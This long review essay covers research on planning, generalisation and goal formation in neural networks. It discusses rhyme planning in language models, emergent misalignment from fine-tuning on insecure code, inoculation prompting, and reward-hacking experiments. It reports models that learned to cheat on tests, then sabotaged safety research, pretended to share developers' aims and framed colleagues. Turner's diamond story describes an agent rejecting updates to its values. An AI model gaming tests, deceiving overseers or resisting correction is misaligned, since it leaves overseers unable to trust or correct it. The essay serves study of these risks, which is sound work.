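In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes prepares a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse, although it writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time and could improvise the rhyme when it gets there. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the key experiment. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" changed the second line's ending, but only if the researchers did this at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per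 cent of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

A model can represent a later word without having planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Its future output could be predicted, although counting requires no planning. They set two conditions for planning. The representation must cause the model to write the later word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to choose earlier words that make the later one fit (backward planning). Haiku met both, since changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

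Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes. In an easy task, the models continued "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", a choice that depends on already representing the word "accountant". The largest model, with 14 billion weights, usually wrote "an" when it should, while the smallest two always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely. In a harder task, the models wrote couplets. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so there was little sign that the planned rhyme shaped the words leading up to it.

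Other researchers have looked at more models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested. When they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The other two models almost never switched, because they relied on the last word of the first line throughout and did not use the rhyme information at the line break.

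Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model had 70 billion weights and the Gemma model 27 billion. Small models may lack the mechanism, though. Jacopin tested four models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Adding a feature for a rhyming word at the line break usually made the models write that word at the start of the next line and had no effect on the rhyme, so the feature worked more like a reflex than a plan. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Anthropic finding, because the models were much smaller and the method of finding features was different.

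Verse is the closest match so far to a contextual influence that calls on planning. The first line of a couplet triggers the language model Haiku to select a final word for the next line, such as "rabbit", and then to choose words that lead to it. This resembles Cushman's idea of a habit that sets a goal. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so this preparation seems specific to text that needs it.

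The match is incomplete because the evidence comes from different models. The Anthropic researchers showed backward planning in the Haiku model, whereas Ma and Rui compared verse with prose in open models. The goal also lasts for only one line. None of these studies shows a single network in which an influence starts when its trigger appears, uses planning to reach an outcome, and stops when the trigger is gone.

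Hanna and Ameisen's results are also a problem for the idea of a shared planner. They found one mechanism for choosing "an" and another for couplets, and concluded that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most in training. This fits Udell's suggestion that some shards have private world models better than Turner's view that all shards share one.

### Written reasoning as a shared planner

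Language models can also plan in writing. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence becomes part of the input for what follows. An influence that can get a goal into the text therefore doesn't need its own planning machinery.

Suppose a language model is arranging a trip, and the user mentions being short of money. This activates an influence that makes the model more likely to write "I should find the cheapest route". The model then uses its general ability to continue a line of reasoning to list trains and buses, compare fares and check the connections. In another conversation, the user mentions a wheelchair, and a different influence leads the model to write that every change must be step-free. The model uses the same general ability to work out how to arrange this. Turner and Pope's candy influence relies on a person's planning ability in the same way.

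A brief influence could direct a long plan in this way. For example, the influence might be active for only one sentence and raise the chance of writing the goal there from 5 to 60 per cent. Once written, the goal becomes a trigger itself and can affect hundreds of later sentences, even if the influence is no longer active. A reflex could start this process, since writing down a familiar goal in a familiar situation requires no foresight.

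Written reasoning can include evaluation and revision as well as a list of steps. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's changes of plan with those of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly with reinforcement learning that often corrects itself in its reasoning. People can read a shared planner that works in writing, which makes it easier to observe than one hidden in a network's activity.

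But the text may not determine the answer. Hanna and Ameisen mention cases in which a model already has an answer and its written reasoning doesn't reflect how it got there. The reasoning would then be like a line of verse written to end in "rabbit". An experimenter can test for this by editing the text. In the travel example, this would mean changing "cheapest" to "fastest" and letting the model continue. If it now picks the fastest route, the written goal is guiding its choice. If it still picks the cheapest, the influence is affecting the answer in some other way.

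### Plans or learned associations?

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that the networks plan. A language model was trained on many itineraries, so it may write "compare the fares, then check the connections" out of habit, because such phrases usually follow a request for a cheap trip. It could do this without predicting what would happen if it skipped a step.

The objection is somewhat persuasive for language models. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that most of its models, after training on planning problems, produced nearly optimal plans for new problems of familiar kinds. Probes could also detect from the models' activity whether an action was valid. But a model can represent which actions are valid without comparing their outcomes. Ma and Rui raise a similar doubt about rhymes. The rhyme might be readable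 from a model's activity at the line break only because the model attends to the rhyming word there. Their interventions suggest that this explanation is right for most of the models they tested, but not for Gemma-3-27B.

That objection has less force for Sokoban. The network did learn associations, such as that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, but a world model may consist entirely of such associations. The network is a planner because it chains them into routes for boards it has not seen and drops the routes that fail. Bush and colleagues found that it also adapted its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level, which does not happen in the normal game. Taufeeque and colleagues enabled a network trained on ten-by-ten boards to solve a forty-by-forty level, where memorised routes for small boards would not have helped, by making the weights that extend paths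 1.4 times as strong.

One experiment could test for both context and planning. Suppose researchers train a network in rooms that contain both cheese and a ring. Under green light only the cheese earns reward, and under blue light only the ring does. Some rooms also have a lever that opens one gate and closes another, so whether pulling it helps depends on where the rewarded object is. During training, the lever appears only under blue light.

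After training, the researchers freeze the weights and put the lever in rooms with green light. Pulling the lever clears the way to the cheese in half of these rooms and blocks it in the rest. A network that has learned to always pull levers, or to always ignore them, will be right half the time. If the cheese influence uses the same planner as the ring influence, the network should pull the lever only where that clears the way, starting with the first room.

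| Test after training | A stored routine for each light | A separate planner for each light | One shared planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lever appears under green light | Right about half the time | Right about half the time | Right nearly every time |
| A new wall blocks the usual way to the cheese, but a detour exists | Gets stuck | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| The researchers disable whatever builds routes under green light | There is nothing to disable | Fails under green light only | Fails under both lights |

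A network could still pass the lever test by using a sophisticated general rule about gates. Testing it in rooms with two levers, after training it only in rooms with one, would make that less likely. The researchers would also have to confirm that each influence depends on its light. Disabling the ring influence should stop the network from seeking the ring under blue light but leave its behaviour under green light unchanged.

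For language models, an invented word could serve as the lever. Researchers might train a model on prose documents that define a "brask" as a small lantern, and use the word nowhere else in training. They would then give the model a first line ending in "task" and add the feature for "brask" at the line break, as the Anthropic researchers did with "green". If the second line ended in "brask" after words about darkness or a flame, the model could not have copied that line from a remembered phrase, because its training included no phrase that led up to the word.

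## How far do they spread beyond the situations that trained them?

A language model that learns in training to cheat on coding tests might also cheat in other situations, such as when it plays chess. Or it might take other kinds of harmful action while it codes, such as hiding a security flaw from the user.

In the formula for bids, the first kind of spread raises the influence's activity g in new contexts, and the second makes its bid b positive for new kinds of action. Either can happen without the other. If the trigger were broad and the push narrow, the model would cheat wherever there is a score but otherwise behave well. With a narrow trigger and a broad push, it would lie, flatter and sabotage, but only in conversations that resemble its coding tasks.

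### Why varied training might favour breadth

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a reason to expect varied training to produce broad motivations. When an AI meets a new training environment, the narrow influences it learned elsewhere are not triggered. If a broader motivation already pushes it toward the actions that earn reward there, training strengthens that motivation. Mallen compares this to the way language models learn general patterns of text, which help with every document, more than they memorise particular documents.

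A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a network chooses between a rewarded action and an unrewarded one in a series of environments. Each environment has its own input, with weight wᵢ, and all the environments share another input, with weight v. The probability of the rewarded action is σ(wᵢ + v), where σ is the function from the juice example. All weights start at 0. Both inputs equal 1 when present, so each update raises the two weights equally. Training moves to the next environment when wᵢ + v reaches 4 and the network takes the rewarded action 98 per cent of the time.

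| Environment | Rewarded action at the start | Weight of the environment's own input at the end | Shared weight at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 88% | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 95% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 97% | 0.25 | 3.75 |

The network learns half of its behaviour in the first environment as a narrow response. By the fourth environment, the shared weight produces nearly all of its behaviour, so the network learns little as a narrow response.

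The shared input could be a representation of what will earn reward, since that is useful in every environment. But Mallen also notes that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as automatic tests and one reward model. If every environment rewards passing tests, then "this will make the tests pass" is a shared input too, and its weight grows as fast as the weight on reward. Training on ten thousand coding problems would then give the motivation to earn reward no advantage over the motivation to pass tests. A model could earn full reward with one motivation for each kind of reward, so the number of tasks matters less than the variety of ways developers score them.

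*Physics of RL* simulates competition between reasoning about reward and working directly on the task. It extends the simulation to many environments, where practice in one also helps in similar ones. When all the environments are equally similar to each other, adding more has the same effect as making the AI learn faster. The kind of reasoning that transfers best between environments benefits most from adding them.

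In the simulations, reasoning about reward could take over even if it started out very rare, as long as there were enough environments. The number of environments required followed roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied that number by about the same factor. This result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward initially gets more reward on average than the direct approach, and that it transfers between environments at least as well. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring both in small language-model experiments, which would be a much better test than further simulation.

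Training on a variety of problems broadens a model's skills. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems from one kind of environment with training on 5,000 from each of four. The mixture led to better results on unfamiliar kinds of problem. But a model can become better at programming in general without acquiring a more general motivation.

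### Simplicity and speed

A preference for simple solutions favours broad motivations, because a single broad motivation may take fewer weights to represent than a separate one for every context. Pressure for speed instead favours narrow responses, which need less reasoning. This pressure can come from the penalty on long answers that developers sometimes include in the reward.

An AI with a broad motivation could avoid most of that reasoning by handling routine cases with habits, as Mallen points out for AIs that seek reward. An observer would then see the broad motivation affect the AI's behavior only when the habits stopped serving that motivation.

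The best evidence that training favours simple solutions comes from fine-tuning, which here means further training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to give harmful answers on just one subject, but that a general tendency to give harmful answers is a more stable and efficient solution. An earlier version, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that penalising changes to the models' answers on other subjects produced models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well.

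In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by varying how quickly the model learned at different stages. None of their strong runs fitted the narrow data equally well while behaving better elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. This suggests that what counts as simple depends on what the model already represents. A network trained on internet text already has a concept of a villain, and strengthening it may be easier than building a concept of someone who is malicious only about medicine.

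### From insecure code to bad advice

This line of research began in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code and no warning about it. The effects spread to both new behaviours and new situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour goes far beyond the training examples.

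Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a security class. These models behaved well on the usual test questions, so the code alone does not explain the spread. A helpful character could write flawed code on request, but slipping it to someone who has not asked for it fits a malicious one.

Context had a large effect even in the original model, whose rate of misaligned answers to the test questions rose from about 20 per cent to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) made the trigger explicit by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained a special marker and 6,000 examples of secure code whose requests did not. The model gave misaligned answers even to general questions when the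 marker was present, and behaved well otherwise.

Ordinary data can produce the same combination without a special marker. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20 per cent that contained fish also contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe. The model later gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

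In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. At 20 per cent insecure code, the model passed the standard test, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it had to format them as text inside Python code. Raising the share of insecure code to 90 per cent increased this figure only to 25 per cent, and without the code format the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent.

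Varied training broadens an influence that works across all the contexts, but it teaches a network to tell contexts apart when they require different behaviour. In the calculation above, every environment strengthened the same shared influence. In the mixed data, the code examples strengthened a harmful influence and the conversations weakened it wherever it affected ordinary chat. The added variety therefore narrowed the trigger, and the influence survived mainly in contexts that looked like code.

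Later training can also remove most of a conditional influence. Dubiński and colleagues took a model trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 helpful conversations. Under the code format, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. This result is much less worrying than the one for mixed data, although even rare failures could matter in a system with many users.

### Changing what spreads with an instruction

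Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would pick up both habits. The researchers instead began each training prompt with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it for the test. The model then answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used this method, which they call inoculation prompting, with an instruction to be malicious and evil, it prevented nearly all of the broad misalignment that training on insecure code otherwise causes.

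The training rule suggests why this works. In the juice example, each update was proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the network already gave to the action, and the same is true in imitation training. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of answering in Spanish, the update is proportional to 0.99. If the instruction raises that chance to 99 per cent, the update is proportional to 0.01, so the model learns little about answering in Spanish that could spread to other situations.

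Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether instructions that bring out a behaviour more strongly before training do more to stop it spreading, as this explanation implies. In four of the five cases they examined, the two effects had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions ignored every request to cheat, but adding those requests during training still reduced its later cheating, which smaller updates cannot easily explain.

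Alternatively, the model may learn to link the behaviour to the instruction, which then triggers it. *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports that even strange instructions can confine bad behaviour to the training topic or to conversations that contain the instruction. The instruction's meaning evidently matters too, because unrelated instructions worked much less well in Wichers and colleagues' coding experiments.

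Such triggers can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler. With the original instruction, they nearly always did, provided the question used the answer format from training. Some also did so often when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The trigger apparently depended more on the instruction's wording than on its meaning.

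The researchers found less of this spread when models trained on their own answers, as in reinforcement learning, or on answers with written reasoning. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly when instructed to. With the same instruction present, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 per cent if it had learned from its own. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding reasoning to the examples reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The reasoning may help because it gives an innocent explanation for each wrong answer.

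### When cheating earns the reward

Reward hacking during reinforcement learning is closer to what happens when companies train agents than imitating harmful answers is. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained models in coding environments used in the company's production training. They told the models about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents. The models learned to cheat and then, in other settings, sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims.

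Dubiński and colleagues report that the researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. The misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Mallen cites this model as having a context-dependent motivation. The result resembles the one for insecure code mixed with conversations, because the corrective examples came mainly from one context. Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using this method to train its commercial models.

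Attempts to reproduce the experiment with open models have had varied results. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. One of their tests puts the model in a trading firm that will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and lets the model frame someone. In two runs, the smallest model, Olmo 7B, framed a colleague 65 and 39 per cent of the time, but gave misaligned answers to Betley's general questions only 2.5 and 3.5 per cent of the time. Cheating may explain only part of this misalignment, since the model also became slightly more misaligned when the environments allowed no cheating.

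In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and prompts that mentioned ways to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable kept misalignment close to the level in those runs.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) found almost no broad misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in a more varied set of coding environments and let the models discover for themselves how to cheat. Both reliably did, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. After training, both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, including a chess game against a strong program. But their scores on six of Anthropic's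 misalignment tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one, as it had before training. Forbidding cheating in the strongest terms during training reduced cheating only briefly and did not make the models more misaligned in other ways.

| Experiment | Models | How they learned about cheating | Misalignment beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models | Documents or prompts | Strong across many tests |
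| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo and GPT-OSS | Documents or prompts | Uneven, mostly in two agent tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts | Clear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | Their own exploration | Almost none |

### Why the results conflict

One possible reading of the table is that misalignment spreads only when researchers tell a model about cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible, since the documents or prompts could activate a concept of cheating that the model links to malice. But telling a model about cheating does not seem to be enough, at least for GPT-OSS-120b, which showed little extra misalignment in Golechha and colleagues' experiments even when the prompt described how to cheat.

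Yudelson and Ivanov found that both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code. The training method therefore matters, perhaps because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while imitation can push it toward answers it would almost never give. This explanation fits the lower rates of misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found when models were trained on their own answers.

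The spread probably also depends on what a model already associates with cheating. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to expose weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

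The same method worked when it did not have to overcome an existing association. Jose and Stastny wrote documents that linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. Learning to cheat made a model trained on these documents give consequentialist reasons much more often, but had no such effect on the original model. A push can therefore spread through whatever associations the model has to kinds of action that the reward did not cover. The experiment also shows that asking a model what it thinks of cheating is a poor way to predict how the push will spread.

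It is unclear how the variety of ways to cheat affects this second kind of spread. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few ways to cheat, but that many different ones would favour a general mechanism, which is more likely to affect the model's character. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied ways to cheat and found less misalignment. They consider the opposite explanation, that a model with only a few tricks comes to see itself as a cheat, while a model with many just learns many skills. They also doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, so variety alone cannot easily explain the conflicting results.

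Misalignment may spread less often than the published results suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report wrote that several earlier attempts to produce misalignment that spreads through reinforcement learning had failed and were never published. Another commenter asked whether the report's models would have answered general questions badly if the prompts had looked like coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues' results make that a reasonable concern, although several of the tests with near-zero scores placed the models in agent-like situations.

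### What to expect in an unfamiliar setting

Yudelson and Ivanov think that their models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. In new environments, the models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. In one maze task, they could have found the file that determined the score, but they usually did not look for it. On the few occasions when they found it, they exploited it. A strong general drive to earn reward should have made them search. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a slight penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged exploration, which would be an example of pressure for speed.

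The toolkit explanation is less convincing for GPT-OSS-120b than for Kimi. Højmark and colleagues tested cheating versions of both models and found that the GPT-OSS version had become much more willing to adopt a grader's preferred coding style, which knowing many ways to rig a test would not explain. The trigger for this behavior may still be fairly narrow, since those tests also consisted of short programming tasks.

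Suppose an agent learned to cheat on coding tests, and a company then puts it in charge of a warehouse. The table shows what the agent would do there under different kinds of spread.

| What the agent learned | The warehouse's performance score has an obvious loophole | The loophole takes effort to find | Nobody keeps score, but the agent could frame a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toolkit of tricks | Uses it if it resembles a known trick | Probably misses it | Leaves the colleague alone |
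| A general drive to score well | Uses it | Searches for it and uses it | Has no reason to frame anyone |
| A broadly harmful character | May use it | May search for it | May frame the colleague |

An agent whose harmful character has a coding trigger would behave well in all three situations as long as nothing in them resembled coding. But a warehouse agent might well write a script to sort the orders and run tests to check it. The influence could then become active during a job that has little to do with programming, and affect decisions about staff as well as code. A safety test consisting only of questions about warehouses would miss this.

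## Would they merge into stable goals?

An agent that behaves well in a warehouse but badly whenever it tests a script might notice the difference, consider which way it wants to behave, and try to change. This kind of reasoning about its own motivations, called reflection, could turn many contextual influences into a few broad and lasting goals. Training alone may also consolidate some influences, as it did in the models for which a general harmful tendency was more stable than a narrow one. Arguments that capable agents would go further are based on bargaining among influences, a preference for simple values, and the disadvantages of inconsistency.

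### A story about diamonds

In 2022, Turner described how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that makes many diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are far simpler than human values, and he admitted that he made up many of the details. He wanted to show in concrete steps how shards could turn into a stable utility function.

The AI first learns to predict its observations and to imitate people, some of whom walk up to diamonds because they want them. Engineers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. Later tasks include chess games and mazes, but every reward still comes with a diamond at the end, so the diamond influence grows more than the influences toward chess or mazes. The engineers also offer bets, rewarding the AI for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds and penalising it for choosing two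 diamonds for certain. This pushes it toward the option with the larger expected number of diamonds, 2.5 rather than two.

From there, the argument runs as follows.

1. The diamond influence becomes active in most situations and uses the agent's general planning ability.
2. The agent learns to predict its own behaviour, including which influences a situation will activate and how further training would change them.
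3. The active influences reject plans that would weaken them, because an agent that cared less about diamonds would gather fewer.
4. Some of the agent's inconsistent choices are bad for one influence and no better for any other, and the agent can find a policy that avoids them.
5. The influences therefore agree on one policy, which amounts to a utility function that is active everywhere and that the agent does not want to change.

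Turner supports the second step with the example of someone who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. If they don't know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag and leave the house without eating. Turner's AI keeps learning to predict what it will observe, so it has to learn about its own triggers. A network with frozen weights gets no such correction, though it may have learned something about itself before the freeze.

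As with the robot and its rubbish, the third step works only if the influence is active when no diamond is in sight, so Turner needs the first step. He imagines the agent testing each update on a copy of itself and restoring an earlier version if its values have shifted. The agent also has to guard against changes in the balance among its influences. A new setting might activate some other influence more strongly, or one influence might suddenly rewrite the rest, which Turner calls an "internal coup".

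### When one choice serves both

Turner illustrates the fourth step with an agent that has one influence toward acquiring diamonds and another toward looking at them. Some diamonds are nearby, so it goes to look at them and misses a brief chance to gain 100 more elsewhere.

Suppose the agent has an hour. Looking takes 20 minutes, after which the looking influence fades. Fetching the 100 diamonds takes 10 minutes, but the offer expires in 15 minutes. In the formula for bids, let the looking influence add 5 to the score for looking now, and the acquiring influence add 3 to the score for fetching. Their exponentials are 148.4 and 20.1, so the agent looks first 88 per cent of the time.

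| Order | Diamonds gained | Minutes spent looking | Minutes left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look first | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Fetch first | 100 | 20 | 30 |

Fetching first gains 100 diamonds without reducing looking time. If the agent can foresee both results, neither influence should weigh against a policy of taking brief opportunities first.

This assumes that the looking influence favors plans according to how long the agent looks, regardless of when. A reflex to look at whatever glitters does not respond to predictions about the next ten minutes, so the prospect of a later look would not weaken it. Only influences that use predictions can be part of such a compromise. The others could still disrupt the new policy, and the agent would have to plan around them, like the office worker who takes the long corridor to avoid the candy.

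### When no choice serves both

Now suppose the agent can gather ten diamonds a minute for the whole hour, and the looking influence never fades. Looking always takes time from gathering, so however the agent divides the hour, it cannot do better by one measure without doing worse by the other.

The agent then needs a way to weigh the two. Let w be the bargaining weight of the acquiring influence, between 0 and 1, and let 1 − w be the weight of the looking influence. One rule scales each result so that the best possible hour counts as 1 and maximises the weighted sum:

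w × (diamonds/600) + (1 − w) × (minutes looking/60)

Another rule, which economists use for bargaining, maximises a product:

(diamonds/600)^w × (minutes looking/60)^(1 − w)

The product is highest when the agent spends a share w of the hour on gathering.

| Weight of acquiring (w) | Result of the sum | Result of the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 diamonds, 60 minutes looking | 240 diamonds, 36 minutes looking |
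| 0.6 | 600 diamonds, 0 minutes looking | 360 diamonds, 24 minutes looking |
| 0.9 | 600 diamonds, 0 minutes looking | 540 diamonds, 6 minutes looking |

Changing the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses the whole outcome under the first rule and shifts 12 minutes under the second. The agent's final goals therefore depend on the weights and the rule, not just on removing waste. The story does not show how training would produce either one.

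In Turner's account, the bargain includes only the shards that are active when it takes place. An agent might therefore give looking a substantial weight if it reflects with diamonds in front of it, and none if it reflects in an empty room. Turner expects acquiring to dominate because the bets and the varied tasks made it active almost everywhere. He does not need an exact weight, since he wants an AI that makes many diamonds and thinks a pure diamond maximiser would be extremely hard to build. But someone who hopes that a particular weak influence, such as a reluctance to deceive, will survive needs to know much more about the bargain.

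### Which influences survive reflection?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, objected that the result of reflection depends heavily on how the agent resolves its conflicts. His example was someone who really enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is more noticeable, but we can't infer from that which of the two feelings the person will keep after thinking it over.

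The formula for bids shows how the weaker influence could come to outweigh the stronger one. Suppose that during a quarrel, enjoyment adds 4 to the score for mocking and unease adds 1 to the score for holding back. The person mocks 95 per cent of the time. Later, alone, they consider what sort of person to be. The unease is still fully active, but the enjoyment is only a tenth as active as before, so it adds 0.4. The chance that they decide to go on mocking is now 35 per cent.

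In Soares's other example, it is not obvious which influence would prevail. He suggests that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, yet people can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might resolve it by concluding that they should care just as much about people they cannot see, or that they care too much about the people in front of them.

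He also doubted that training would produce a single diamond influence. The agent might learn to like glittering things, stones cut in certain ways or being close to a diamond. Tasks hard enough to make it intelligent would also reward motivations unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. If the outcome is hard to predict with two influences, it would be much harder to predict with hundreds.

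Turner replied that an influence's strength is still some evidence that it will survive, because people are more likely to endorse what they often enjoy. He agreed that strength in one context is not enough and that an influence must be active broadly and during reflection. But he thought the mocking example showed one understandable way for an influence to lose, by conflicting directly with other powerful influences such as kindness. Influences toward diamonds and staples would compete only for materials and energy. The agent could divide these between them, for instance by using each kind of comet for whichever product it suits better. And if the influence toward diamonds mostly determines the agent's decisions when it considers adopting a new utility function, the agent will reject one that leads to few diamonds.

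This answers the worry that reflection could remove anything for no reason. It does not show that the diamond influence will be the strong one when the agent reflects, which is what Soares doubted. Others in the discussion proposed that the influences most closely tied to planning would have an advantage during reflection, since they drive it. An urge to eat ice cream on sight would then be a quirk that the rest of the agent has to manage. If so, the agent's curiosity might last longer than its diamond influence.

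Someone else suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. Developers could have the agent reason about its own values during training and reward it for concluding in favour of diamonds. This might make the influence more active in that context, but it could also teach the agent to write the approved conclusion whenever it expects a reward.

The discussion also drew evidence from how many children people have. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet richer and better educated people tend to have fewer children, often because they use their greater means to pursue other things they value. Most still have some, which suggests that new options can change the balance among old motivations without eliminating any. However, much of the change came from contraception and the decline of religion, not just from reflection.

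### Old values as special cases

An agent could also become more consistent by changing what it thinks its values are about. Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as examples of a simpler, broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to care mainly about maximising welfare and see most other moral rules as means to it.

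This differs from the bargain because an agent can completely stop valuing something for its own sake. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it helps, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo says that, in Turner's terms, the negotiation could produce a coalition in which some shards have almost no power. He is therefore sceptical of arguments that use shards to conclude that the risk from AI is very low.

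The argument starts with an agent that has learned several values, such as obedience, honesty and curiosity, from strategies that earned reward. In unfamiliar situations, these values conflict or don't settle what to do. Because the agent or its training process favours simplicity, the agent adopts a broader value that leads to most of the same choices, and follows it even where the old values would have led to different ones. Obedience and human morality might become "doing what the human would have wanted, in some idealized setting". Curiosity and a habit of collecting tools might become a desire for power. The process could therefore make an AI safer or more dangerous.

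Ngo contrasts simplicity with what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values and goals. Ordinary training has some of both, since it is biased toward simple solutions but changes weights in small steps, which tends to keep what is already there. An AI could also reason its way to a broader value, and further training might then build that conclusion into its weights.

A commenter on *Value systematization* objected that the human examples come from people doing moral philosophy, which is nothing like adjusting weights. He also saw no reason for an agent to replace its original values with a simpler principle. If it values three things and finds a simple principle behind them, it can use the principle as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original values. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague for such checks. Many people think it right to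 pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley toward one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone onto the track. They may also think that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. These opinions conflict, so they cannot all guide the person in a new case.

But an agent can act without resolving such conflicts. Another commenter asked why it should not follow whichever value feels stronger in the moment, as people do all the time. The office worker can take candy on quiet days and write reports when a deadline is near without working out how the two compare. Conflicts can also make values more complicated. An agent might add an exception each time two rules conflict, much as an expert chess player's rules become more numerous and specific with experience.

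Ngo gives reasons to expect less value systematisation in AI. People feel a strong urge to systematise their morals but hardly any to systematise their taste in food. Large networks also have more capacity than brains, so their values may not need to be as simple. He also describes an opposite process, value concretisation, in which values become narrower. Suppose an AI has learned to acquire all kinds of resources and is then trained further where money is the only resource. Wanting money now earns as much reward as wanting resources in general. If the desire for money is also simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear.

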